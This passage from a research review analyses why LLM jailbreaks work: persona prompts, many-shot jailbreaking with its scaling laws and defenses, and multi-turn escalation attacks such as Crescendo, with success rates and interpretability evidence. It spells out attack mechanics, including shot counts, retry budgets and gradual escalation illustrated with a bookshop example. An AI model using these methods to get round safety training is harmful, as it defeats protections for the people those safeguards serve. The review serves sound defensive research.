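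Those results fit the persona explanation well, but the same prompts succeeded only 0% or 1% of the time on the original, unmodified models. The study shows that a prompt can activate a malicious character that training has put there, but not whether ordinary role-play jailbreaks activate a similar character in ordinary models. It also compared successful persona prompts with failed plain requests, so it can't separate the effect of the persona prompt from that of the attack's success. Failed persona prompts would have been a better control. And since the researchers averaged activations over the answer, some of the "evil" activity may reflect the malicious text that the model was writing. Su and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational. Lu and colleagues' steering results are stronger on this point, because harmful answers decreased when they changed the persona.

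### What happens before the first token

The early-token explanation is partly right about role-play. The loss of refusal does become visible at the start of the answer, and the state of a few formatting tokens (three to seven in Chowdhury and colleagues' models) largely determines the whole answer. A defender of the explanation could reasonably call this shallow, because much of the model's safety depends on a small part of the computation that can be changed.

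Even so, those tokens belong to the prompt. Prefilling doesn't change the model's state at those tokens, but role-play weakens the signal before the model produces its first token. The model omits "I cannot" because of how it processed the persona, scenario and instructions, so the strong form of the early-token explanation reverses cause and effect here.

Role-play also loosens the tie between an answer's opening and the rest of it. When Qi and colleagues forced a refusal prefix onto base models, nearly all the harm disappeared. By contrast, at least 29 of the Falcon-Mamba answers became harmful after a disclaimer that steering had induced. A disclaimer is weaker than a flat refusal, and Zhao and colleagues conceded that their refusal direction might track the words of refusal more than the decision to refuse. Still, the result is what one would expect if the context keeps favoring compliance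 after the opening. Su and colleagues found, conversely, that a compliant opening was not enough to produce harmful help, at least in the small models they tested. They tried an older method that trains a model to comply when a trigger appears. The resulting answers usually began with a compliant phrase but contained nothing usable, so by their strict standard the method succeeded 0% of the time. Models that had learned a malicious character gave usable instructions in 89% and 95% of cases under their own trigger.

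If refusal fails because it never learned to withstand a change of persona, then training should be able to teach it to. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, start from the idea that a persona may change a model's style but should not change what it refuses. Their training compares the model's output for a harmful request $q$ with its output for the same request under a persona $p$, and penalizes the gap:

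$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{p,q}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid q)\;\|\;\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p, q)\big)\right]$$

The distribution on the left is the model's own behavior without a persona, which training holds fixed as the teacher. Alongside this term, Li and colleagues trained the model to prefer safe answers over harmful ones, both with and without personas, and to keep answering ordinary questions. They tested it on personas it had not seen in training. Average attack success fell from 60.1% to 5.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 30.2% to 5.2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

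Most of that improvement did not need the teacher term. Without it, the rest of the training still brought the rates down to 9.9% and 7.2%. Covering role-play prompts in safety training was therefore nearly sufficient by itself, as one would expect from mismatched generalization. The teacher term copies the model's ordinary refusals into the role-play setting, however shallow those refusals may be, and does not teach the model to recover from a harmful start. The success of this training suggests that getting the usual refusal to appear is enough against role-play, and that the refusal's depth is a separate problem.

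The training had moderate side effects. The models' scores on a test of role-playing ability barely changed, so they could still play characters, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.4% to 9.1% for Qwen and from 12.8% to 17.9% for Llama. After training, persona attacks succeeded most often on one set of requests, which Llama answered harmfully 13.3% of the time. The original Llama had answered those requests harmfully at the same rate without a persona.

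## Many-shot jailbreaking

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes a prompt containing a long series of invented exchanges, known as shots, in which a user makes harmful requests and an assistant answers every one. The attacker's real request comes at the end. The shots demonstrate the character the attacker wants the model to play, instead of describing it as a role-play prompt would.

Anil, Durmus and colleagues scaled up this attack in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). Other researchers had already tried it with a handful of examples. During 2023, the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million, which left room for hundreds of examples. The plain version of the attack only works through a developer's interface, because consumer chat products don't let users insert invented replies.

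The main target was Anthropic's Claude 2.0. The attack failed with five shots and worked consistently with 256. Live Science's *'Jailbreaking' AI services like ChatGPT and Claude 3 Opus is much easier* gives the success rates at 256 shots as 75% for deception, nearly 70% for discrimination, 55% for regulated content and 40% for violent or hateful answers. Harmful answers were still becoming more frequent at the longest prompt lengths, nearly 70,000 tokens.

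Anil and colleagues also used many-shot jailbreaking to elicit behavior other than help with harmful requests. In one test, they asked yes-or-no questions about malign traits such as psychopathy. About 128 shots were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B answer as a malign character would. In another test, they asked harmless questions after giving examples in which the assistant insulted the user, and Claude 2.0 almost always responded with insults too.

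### The power law

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, a model given a few English words with their French translations will translate the next word without being told to. Anil and colleagues suspected that many-shot jailbreaking uses the same ability, but with harmful examples.

A success rate is a poor instrument for checking this, because it stays near zero until the attack is already strong. They therefore measured the loss, or negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer. Averaged over many requests, the loss followed a power law in the number of shots $n$:

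$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ shots})\right] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here $C$ sets the level of the loss, $\alpha$ sets how quickly it falls as examples are added, and $K$ is the loss's lower limit. If $K$ is zero, the law is a straight line on a log-log plot, where $C$ determines the intercept and $\alpha$ the slope.

Take invented constants, with $C = 20$, $\alpha = 1/2$ and $K = 0$, so that the loss is $20/\sqrt{n}$:

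| Shots | Loss | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 16 | 5 | 0.007 |
| 64 | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| 256 | 1.25 | 0.29 |
| 1,024 | 0.625 | 0.54 |

Every fourfold increase in shots halves the loss, with no abrupt change at any point. Someone who counted only successful attacks would still see a model that looked safe at 16 shots and failed somewhere in the hundreds.

The loss on the target answers also fell roughly as a power law as the number of examples grew on six ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, including TriviaQA and LogiQA. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that jailbreaks and ordinary learning from examples share a mechanism. It can't be more than that, because they also derived similar curves from two different mechanisms in a simplified transformer. If the mechanism is shared, developers will find it hard to remove the vulnerability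 without damaging an ability that users want. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from examples on many tasks, so they needed fewer shots to reach a given probability of a harmful answer.

For a yes-or-no question, the answer is a single token, and the loss directly measures how likely that token is. For a written answer, the loss is summed over every token, and on the deception requests it is above 500. Raising the probability of a compliant first token from 0.01 to nearly 1 would lower that figure by only 4.6. Any decrease beyond that must come from later tokens, and some of it may reflect the model learning the style of the examples rather than becoming more likely to comply. The counts of harmful answers are therefore better evidence that the model refused less often.

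### What safety training changed

Anil and colleagues next measured how safety training changed the law. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised the intercept, which makes a harmful answer less likely when the prompt contains few or no examples, but neither flattened the slope. They then trained on attack prompts of up to ten shots followed by harmless replies, and tested with up to 30 shots. The intercept rose again, but the slope hardly changed, and they saw no significant change in $K$.

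In the invented example, suppose training triples $C$ from 20 to 60. At 256 shots, the loss rises from 1.25 to 3.75, and the probability of the harmful answer falls from 0.29 to about 0.02. But the attacker needs only nine times as many shots to bring the loss back down to 1.25, because $60/\sqrt{n} = 1.25$ at $n = 2{,}304$. If training instead halved the exponent and left $C$ at 20, the attacker would need 65,536 shots to reach the same loss. A floor of $K = 3$ would keep the probability below 5% for any number of shots.

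Anil and colleagues concede that raising the intercept may be enough for a model with a short context window. But other attacks can lower it again. When they added an instruction to begin with a compliant phrase to each example, harmful answers became more likely at every length tested. Wei and colleagues had studied this instruction as one of their competing-objectives prompts.

### A task or a character

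One can describe the examples as teaching the model the task of answering similar requests in the same way, or as changing its estimate of which character is speaking. Under the persona selection model, a run of compliant answers is evidence that the speaker is not the usual assistant.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, gave this kind of updating a precise form. They suppose that a model has several candidate patterns in mind, gives each a prior probability, and revises these by Bayes' rule after every example. With one harmful and one safe pattern, the odds after $n$ examples are

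$$\frac{p(\text{harmful} \mid n)}{p(\text{safe} \mid n)} = \frac{\rho_h}{\rho_s}\left(\frac{P_h}{P_s}\right)^{\kappa n}$$

where $\rho_h$ and $\rho_s$ are the priors, $P_h$ and $P_s$ are the probabilities that each pattern gives to an example, and $\kappa$ is how much the model extracts from one example. Suppose that each example doubles the odds and that the harmful pattern starts at 1 to 1,000. Ten examples bring the odds to about even. If safety training pushes the starting odds down to 1 in a million, the attacker needs only ten examples more.

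This suggests why training moves the intercept and not the slope. Training may lower the prior on harmful behavior while leaving intact what the model has learned about that behavior. Arora and colleagues checked this on small transformers trained from scratch on text from five known random processes. Light fine-tuning toward one process strongly changed the priors but not what the models had learned about the other four. They then compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. The tuned model had a lower prior on harmful behavior, but with enough examples both versions gave the harmful pattern a probability close to 1.

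A logistic curve and a power law fit about as well as the Bayesian law. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.160 for the logistic curve and 0.168 for the power law, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues say that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it.

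Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, brought the persona into the experiment. They used questionnaires on psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two nihilistic outlooks, and put up to 128 answers in the prompt. At the same time they steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a direction for each persona. Their model of the result is

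$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + a m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model answers as the persona would, $b$ is its initial leaning, $m$ is the strength of the steering and $N$ is the number of examples. The exponent, which differs from the one in Anil and colleagues' law, makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. If $b$ is −6, $\gamma$ is 1 and the exponent is ½, then without steering the persona becomes the more likely speaker at 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 lowers this to 16 examples, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64.

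The equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out results and 0.97 with the number of examples at which the persona took over. Steering and examples therefore behave as if they changed the same quantity inside the model, as they should if the persona reading is correct. There were exceptions, such as Phi-4-mini-instruct, where steering had no clear effect.

But the same equation fitted a task with no persona, where the examples swapped the labels of positive, neutral and negative sentences. In this theory, characters and labeling rules are both kinds of hidden concept, so we can't tell from a good fit which of them a many-shot prompt brings out.

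Spillover would separate the two readings, because a character has habits that the examples never displayed. An experiment by Anil and colleagues comes close to testing this. They asked for deceptive content after examples from every category of misuse except deception, and the attack worked as well as it did with matching examples. It failed when all the examples were of discrimination. The character reading can explain this difference, since varied examples suggest an assistant who will answer anything, while examples of discrimination suggest only a bigoted one. But the task reading explains it nearly as well, because varied examples also define a broader task.

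Another of their findings slightly favors the persona reading. When they replaced the usual user and assistant markers with other labels, the model's internal representations of the new labels came to resemble those of the real ones over successive examples, as if the model were inferring each speaker's role from context. A more direct test would track a model's position on the Assistant Axis as the examples accumulate.

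Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, adopt an extreme form of the learning view and treat the examples as temporary fine-tuning. They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and mapped them onto axes that mostly separate harmful from harmless prompts. With one example, the activations for a harmful request were among those for harmful prompts. As the number of examples rose to 16, the activations for the same request gradually moved to the harmless side.

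The fine-tuning interpretation is less well supported than this measurement. Its derivation starts by writing the effect of the examples as a small training step, so it largely assumes the equivalence rather than proving it. The drift also doesn't show whether the model has lost its recognition of harm or only its tendency to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that the end of the prompt reflects refusal more than recognition of harm, so a request that has drifted toward the harmless side there may still register as harmful at its own tokens.

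### Length without harmful examples

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) concluded in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that the content of the examples hardly matters, which contradicts an assumption of both readings. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 harmful requests, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. To separate the effect of prompt length from that of the number of examples, they used short, medium and long examples, which took 2,048, 512 and 128 shots respectively to fill the window. Attack success depended mainly on the length of the prompt, not on the number of examples.

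Prompts filled with ordinary questions and harmless answers worked about as well as prompts filled with harmful exchanges, and better in the Llama models. Repeating a single harmless exchange also worked about as well. In the Llama 3.1 models, even meaningless placeholder text was more effective than harmful examples. As prompts got longer, the success rate typically peaked at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length.

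These results are hard to explain under either reading, because harmless exchanges should teach the model a harmless task and be evidence for its default persona. Hundreds of exchanges without a refusal could still show an assistant who always answers, and Kim and colleagues suggest something similar. But that can't explain the results with placeholder text, which shows no assistant at all.

The results are less damaging than they look because most of the prompts also opened with a malicious role instruction. With a harmless instruction, the models largely resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. Much of the study therefore measures how filler affects a role-play jailbreak that is already in place, whereas Anil and colleagues relied on the examples themselves. Kim and colleagues also suspect that their harmful examples, which came from public datasets, may have been less novel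 to the models than examples generated by an unaligned model.

In their most interesting result, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B behaved as both readings predict. It gave harmful answers more often after harmful examples but not after harmless ones. After instruction tuning, the model was less vulnerable to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks. If that training taught the model to resist only long runs of harmful exchanges, its weakness to harmless ones would be a case of mismatched generalization.

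Prompt length alone can make some models refuse harmful tasks more often and others less often. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave harmful tasks to agents, which are models that act through software tools, and padded the prompts with up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only to half the original rate according to its text. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate. By 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so its lower refusal rate did not lead to successful misuse.

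*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) examines how filler might weaken refusal. A transformer spreads a fixed total of attention over the tokens it has read. In four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues measured how much of the last prompt token's attention went to the harmful request. They replaced varying proportions of the text surrounding the request with a placeholder in working jailbreaks, including many-shot prompts. The more of that text they left intact, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received. Prompt length does not explain the trend, because they replaced the text instead of deleting it.

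Sharpening the model's attention, so that it concentrates on fewer tokens, made the attacks less effective. This is weaker causal evidence than it seems because, as Hu and colleagues point out, a model with sharpened attention may focus on the jailbreak text, lose track of the request and fail to give a relevant harmful answer.

Competition for attention would explain why both harmful examples and filler can weaken refusal, but not why a model starts insulting people who ask harmless questions, or why examples of discrimination fail to unlock deception. Those results must depend on what the examples contain. Long prompts probably make the request less prominent and, if they contain examples, also show the model how to answer instead of refusing.

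### Defenses against many-shot prompts

Anil and colleagues had more success defending the model by changing the prompt than by retraining it. Placing examples of refusals at the front of the prompt lowered the success rate of a 205-shot attack on the deception requests only from 61% to 54%, but placing warnings about jailbreaks before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. They didn't measure how the warnings affected the model's usefulness.

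Chen and colleagues added one example of a harmful request being refused to 32-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, and its effect depended heavily on where they put it. On HarmBench requests, the attacks succeeded 63.5% of the time without the example, 58.0% with it at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it after the attacker's request. The example barely increased refusals of harmless prompts, with the rate on one test rising from 9.0% to 9.2%.

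A simple count of evidence can't explain that, because one refusal should not outweigh 32 compliant answers, and the order of the examples makes no difference in either Bayesian model. Chen and colleagues say that the added example pulls the representation of the request back toward safety, but an example that comes after the request can't change the activations at the request. It can only affect later activations, including those at the start of the answer. In that respect it resembles a forced refusal prefix, so its success is little evidence of what causes the harm.

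The same paper reports a fairly recent test of models with long context windows, though none of the models is current. At 32 shots, the attack succeeded 10.2% of the time against GPT-4o and 10.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 256 shots, its success rate was 10.7% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% against DeepSeek-V3. Escalation over several turns succeeded far more often against both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The exact figures deserve some caution because the main results put Qwen2.5-7B at 39.5% with 32 shots, while a separate experiment puts it at 22.0% with 32 shots and 39.5% only with 256.

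Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) report in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that retraining can flatten the slope after all. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, a mixture of normal conversations and many-shot attacks in which the final reply returned to proper behavior. They also tested removing the user and assistant markers from the user's text, which forces an attacker to invent substitutes. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated successful attacks at the longest prompts tested (up to 48 shots), and the slope flattened or reversed on three of four datasets. The model could still learn harmless tasks from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before.

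This contradicts Anil and colleagues, perhaps because the two studies trained on different numbers of shots. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on 8 to 65 shots for insults and 8 to 49 for harmful requests, so their tests stayed within the range the model had seen. The line was flat up to 48 shots, but it may not stay flat at 500.

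On the fourth dataset, the slope still pointed toward more harm after fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery project that the attack would start to work there at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They put the model's context window at 8,192 tokens, a quarter of that length. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models at up to 128,000 tokens, so a 32,000-token attack would fit.

### A gradual rise and a forced opening

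Prefilling forces a non-refusing opening in a single step. In a many-shot attack, such an opening becomes more likely as examples accumulate, and the model's state at the end of the prompt has shifted before it produces a token.

The early-token explanation can account for this gradual rise. Suppose that the chance of a non-refusing opening follows Bigelow and colleagues' equation with the invented constants above, and that such an opening leads to harm nine times in ten. The probability of harm is then about 0.002 without examples, 0.45 with 36 and 0.88 with 100, which is close to the 0.9 that prefilling would produce immediately. On this account, safety training adds a fixed weight in favor of refusal at the opening, and the accumulating examples eventually outweigh it. A fixed weight would also be consistent with a higher intercept and an unchanged slope.

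Anil and colleagues' tests with adversarial suffixes offer some support for the idea that many-shot examples also act on the opening of the answer. A suffix optimized for a compliant opening greatly raised the probability of a harmful answer when the prompt held no examples, but had much less effect when it held many. That would make sense if the examples had already made a compliant opening likely, leaving the suffix little to add. Anil and colleagues suspect instead that the suffix becomes less effective when its position in the prompt changes.

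Even so, the explanation in this form covers only the point where the model switches from refusing to complying. The examples' steadily growing influence comes from in-context learning, which produces similar curves on trivia questions that no model was trained to refuse. Two of the experiments involve no refusal prefix. A model that answers a harmless question with an insult would otherwise have answered politely, so there was no "I cannot" to displace. In Bigelow and colleagues' questionnaires, the persona's answer is "Yes" to half of the statements and "No" to the other half. The first token is the whole answer, but the examples can't work by favoring one opening word, because the right word depends on the statement.

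The examples also stay in the context after the model begins its answer. A prefill does too, but it is only part of one answer, while a many-shot prompt contains hundreds of complete ones. A model trained to recover from a harmful opening would have to stop partway through its answer despite all those examples of an assistant that kept going.

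## Escalation over several turns

In an escalation attack, the model writes the earlier answers itself, whereas in a many-shot prompt the attacker invents them. The user starts with a harmless question on a related topic, asks for more about something in the answer, and continues this way until the model supplies what it would have refused at the start. The user rarely has to name the harmful thing, because each question can refer to the model's last answer.

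The same structure works on a harmless secret. Suppose a bookshop's chat assistant is instructed not to reveal the murderer in a detective novel. It refuses when a customer asks who did it, but another customer finds out in four questions. To keep the counting simple, let each question be 20 tokens long and each answer 100.

| Turn | What the customer asks about | Where the answer starts | How it opens |
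|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The setting and the main characters | Token 21 | "The story takes place" |
| 2 | How the characters know each other | Token 141 | "Most of the guests" |
| 3 | Which of them changes most | Token 261 | "Probably the doctor" |
| 4 | How that character's story ends | Token 381 | "In the final chapter" |

The fourth answer then reports that the police arrest the doctor for the murder. Its first words would suit any answer to that question, and the same is true of the other three answers. A refusal at token 381 would have kept the secret, but the fourth question alone gives no reason to refuse. The reason comes from the questions taken together, or from how the answer will end. By token 381, the model has also written 300 of the preceding 380 tokens.

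Escalation over several turns is hard to account for with the early-token explanation, which depends on the aligned model normally refusing in its opening tokens. Prefilling replaces that refusal. In an escalating conversation, there may be no refusal to replace, because each answer opens as a good answer to its question should.

### Crescendo

The best-known attack of this kind is Crescendo. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) first carried it out by hand on public chat systems in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. It worked on all ten of their tasks with versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Llama, and on nine with Gemini Ultra.

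In an automated version of Crescendo, GPT-4 read the target's latest answer and wrote the next question, for up to ten rounds. On 50 requests from AdvBench, with ten runs per request, the attack succeeded in 56.2% of runs against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro. The same paper's version of many-shot prompting, with 100 examples, succeeded in 37.0% and 35.4% of runs. When a request counted as a success if any of its ten runs worked, Crescendo's rates rose to 98% and 100%. Repetition accounts for a good part of such figures, because an attack that worked one time in five would succeed at least once in ten independent runs 89% of the time.

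The target models sometimes refused. The software then deleted the refused question from the conversation and tried another, up to ten times per run. So a finished Crescendo transcript contains no refusals partly because the attacker has removed them. The bookshop conversation is also the version that worked, and the model might have refused if the customer had worded the third question more bluntly.

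### How earlier turns change the opening

Russinovich and colleagues also measured how earlier turns affect the first token of the answer. They used a mild task, getting Llama-2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The first message asked about the history of swearing, the second asked about a particular word, and the third asked for a paragraph that used "it". The model's refusals usually began with "I" and its compliant answers with "Sure", so the researchers compared the probabilities of those two tokens.

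| Messages in the conversation | Probability of a compliant opening |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First and second | 99.99% |
| Second and third | 17.3% |
| All three | 99.9% |
| All three, but the third names the word | Under 1% |

The earlier messages and answers make a compliant opening likely, whereas in prefilling the attacker writes the opening directly. The first token changes in both cases, which is consistent with the early-token explanation, but that explanation is incomplete without an account of how the earlier turns change it.

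In the last two rows of the table, "it" and the word itself mean the same thing, and the model could not have written the paragraph without working out what "it" referred to. Yet the model almost always started to comply when the request said "it" and almost never when the request used the word. Its refusal seems to have depended on whether the latest message explicitly mentioned the word, not on what the message asked for. This was one task on one model, and the first token doesn't show what the rest of the answer would have contained.

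### The same answer with more history

If the harmful request no longer looks harmful in context, the model's activations should reflect that. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and in a version of it with circuit breakers. This defense retrains a model so that its activations on harmful text become unrelated to the original ones, which disrupts a harmful answer while the model is producing it.

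The defense's developers found that it cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-prompt attacks to 3.8%. But against automated Crescendo attacks with ten harmful objectives, it lowered the success rate only from 64.2% to 54.2%.

To find out why, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. The training data were 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges, each a single prompt and its answer, from the datasets used to build the circuit breakers. The probe was more than 99% accurate for both models on unseen exchanges of the same kind.

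The researchers then carried out five successful Crescendo attacks by hand, because automated judges did not always agree with their definition of success. From each conversation they took the final, harmful answer $r_n$ and kept its wording fixed while changing how much of the conversation came before it. With $p_i$ for the user's messages and $r_i$ for the answers, the text containing the last $k$ exchanges is

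$$x_k = p_{n-k+1}\, r_{n-k+1} \cdots p_n\, r_n$$

The model's input contains only the last question and the harmful answer at $k = 1$, and the whole conversation at $k = n$. For each $k$, the researchers counted the tokens of $r_n$ that the probe classified as harmful.

In both models, that share tended to fall as $k$ rose. The largest drop usually came with the first added exchange, although one of the five attacks did not follow the pattern. With the whole conversation included, the activations for the harmful answer were closer to those for harmless answers than to those for harmful ones. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content, the harmful share rose again. The answer's wording was identical throughout, so only the context can have made the difference.

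Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that because no message in a Crescendo conversation is explicitly harmful, the model's activations stay in a region associated with harmless text and the model keeps complying. This would also explain why circuit breakers did not transfer. They were trained to react to activations typical of harmful text in a single exchange, and the same text no longer produces those activations after several harmless-looking turns.

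The failure of circuit breakers counts against a purely early-token account. Their training covers the activations throughout a harmful answer, so they do not rely on the first few tokens. They still missed more than half of the attacks, apparently because they did not detect that the answers were harmful.

The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from five conversations, two closely related models and one attack. The probe was trained only on single exchanges, so anything unusual about a longer conversation might have changed its output, and the researchers concede that it may have detected some difference other than harmfulness. A useful control would have been to place the same harmful answer after an equally long conversation on an unrelated topic. The measurements also come from the answer's tokens, so they don't show the model's state before it started to write.

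### Harm that can still be detected

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by studying the user's messages instead of the model's answer. They ran Crescendo and two other escalation attacks on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and generated harmless conversations on matching topics. Following Zhao and colleagues' work on single prompts, they recorded activations at the end of the user's message and computed the direction from harmless conversations to attacks.

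This direction separated the two groups better late in the conversation than early, and best when the model had the whole history. It was only weakly related to a second direction, which separated successful attacks from failed ones and served as a stand-in for refusal. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that escalation does not work by suppressing the model's representation of harm.

However, separating two sets of conversations is easier than recognizing harm. A direction computed from attack conversations will contain whatever distinguishes them from ordinary ones, including the habits of the model that wrote the attacker's messages. The directions for the three attacks had only low to moderate similarity to one another, as one would expect if each contained much that was specific to its attack. Husieva and Alvarez did not steer the models either, so it is unclear whether the models use this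 information.

The two studies may be compatible. Bullwinkel and colleagues' probe was trained to recognize harm in a single exchange, and it did not detect the harm in a long conversation. Husieva and Alvarez computed their best-performing direction from long conversations, and it showed a difference. The activations could therefore contain information about the harm, but not in the form that safety training has connected to refusal, which would be a case of mismatched generalization.

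A detector designed for single prompts had the same difficulty. It calculates how a model's weights would have to change to make an answer of "Sure" more likely, and compares this change with the one typical of harmful requests. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 149 successful Crescendo conversations with Llama 3.1 8B and 2,000 real conversations between users and chatbots. When it scored one message at a time, it did no better than guessing. When it scored several messages together, it rated the attacks as safer than the real conversations. The detector reads only the user's messages, though, so it misses anything the model's answers contribute.

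In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four open models, and 69.6% of the attacks succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average. Mismatched generalization is often attributed to a shortage of long conversations in safety training, but that doesn't explain these results well, because developers build chat models for conversations of this length and longer. Safety training could plausibly lack examples in which a harmful request is spread over several acceptable messages, though developers seldom publish their safety data in enough detail for anyone to check.

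### The model's own words

The Crescendo paper suggests another explanation, that models tend to follow patterns in recent text, especially text they wrote themselves. A model that has just described something in detail would then be likely to continue.

They found some support for this by giving Llama-2 70B its previous answer one sentence at a time. The probability that the next answer would open compliantly rose as they added sentences, and it still reached 100% without the sentence that had the greatest effect. When the earlier answer warned that the swear word was controversial, the probability stopped rising.

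Who wrote that answer seems to matter much less. Bullwinkel and colleagues put whole Crescendo conversations into a single user message, which removed the markers showing that the model had written part of the text. The probe's results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. When they instead hid the earlier answers from the final one, the harmful share rose in some of the five attacks but changed little in others, which seem to have depended mostly on the user's questions.

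These results support a simpler version of the explanation, in which the model continues whatever text is in its context. Using several turns mainly saves the attacker work, because the model writes context that the attacker would otherwise have to invent. Splitting a prompt into turns may still matter for other attacks. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), which used prompts disguised with ciphers, reports that identical content could lead to different outcomes depending on whether it was sent in one message or several.

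The persona explanation remains untested for escalation attacks. Lu and colleagues saw models drift from the assistant persona in long conversations about therapy and philosophy, but nobody seems to have published measurements of a model's position on the Assistant Axis during an escalation attack. The attack doesn't require the model to change character. In the bookshop example, the model speaks as a helpful bookseller throughout.

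### Extra attempts and conversation history

All these explanations assume that the conversation itself makes the model comply. But an escalation attack also gives the attacker many chances, which may explain some of its success. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined this by rebuilding five multi-turn attacks from interchangeable parts. These parts plan the conversation, write the questions, reword those that fail, judge the answers, and decide whether to continue or start again.

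They tested the attacks on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench under two budgets. The generous one kept each attack's original settings and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. The tight one allowed ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. The attacks had also used different judges to decide what counted as success, so the researchers checked how many successes three judges would all accept. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5:

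| Attack on GPT-5 | Generous budget | Tight budget | Tight budget, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |

On GPT-5, roughly half of the original success of X-Teaming, Chain of Attack and ActorBreaker came from extra attempts, but none of Crescendo's did. The pattern was similar for the other three targets, GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models, though removing the extra attempts often reduced success by less. Foot-in-the-Door barely relied on extra attempts, but most of its successful attacks did not count as successes under stricter judging.

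It would be wrong to credit everything that survives the tight budget to conversation history. Three retries per turn are already a lot. Suppose that an attack has four turns, that the model refuses a question at turn $t$ with probability $r_t$, and that the attacker can try $m$ wordings, each refused independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{t=1}^{4} \left(1 - r_t^{\,m}\right)$$

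If a model refused the four turns of an attack with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 (invented for illustration), the attack would succeed 45% of the time with one wording per turn, 86% with two and 99% with four. Three retries allow four wordings per turn, so a larger retry budget could add almost nothing. Crescendo's steady results may therefore mean only that it needs few retries. Zhang and colleagues did not test it without retries or with the conversation history removed.

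They did find that an attack's success depends most on how it writes its questions. Replacing Crescendo's question writer with one from another attack substantially lowered its success, while changes to retries and restarts had more moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under controlled conditions, both write each question after reading the target's latest answer, while the other three write their questions in advance. Conversation may therefore help partly because the attacker can use each answer to choose the next question, apart from any effect on the target's activations.

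*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) came closer to separating these two uses of history. The researchers took successful attacks, deleted the earliest questions, and asked the same model the rest in a new conversation, where it wrote new answers. On average, about half the questions were enough to get equally far. Among attacks that had taken two turns, more than half worked with the last question alone. In those cases, the earlier turn had helped the attacker find a prompt that worked without it. The method probably somewhat overstates how often this happens, because a model's answers vary from run to run and each shortened version gives the attack another chance to succeed.

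About half of the questions were still needed, and their order can also matter. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey that includes experiments, compared a direct harmful request with two multi-turn strategies. One repeated the refused request in slightly different words, while the other, Foot-in-the-Door, moved gradually from harmless topics to the harmful request.

| Target model | Direct request | Repeated request | Escalation |
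|---|---|---|---|
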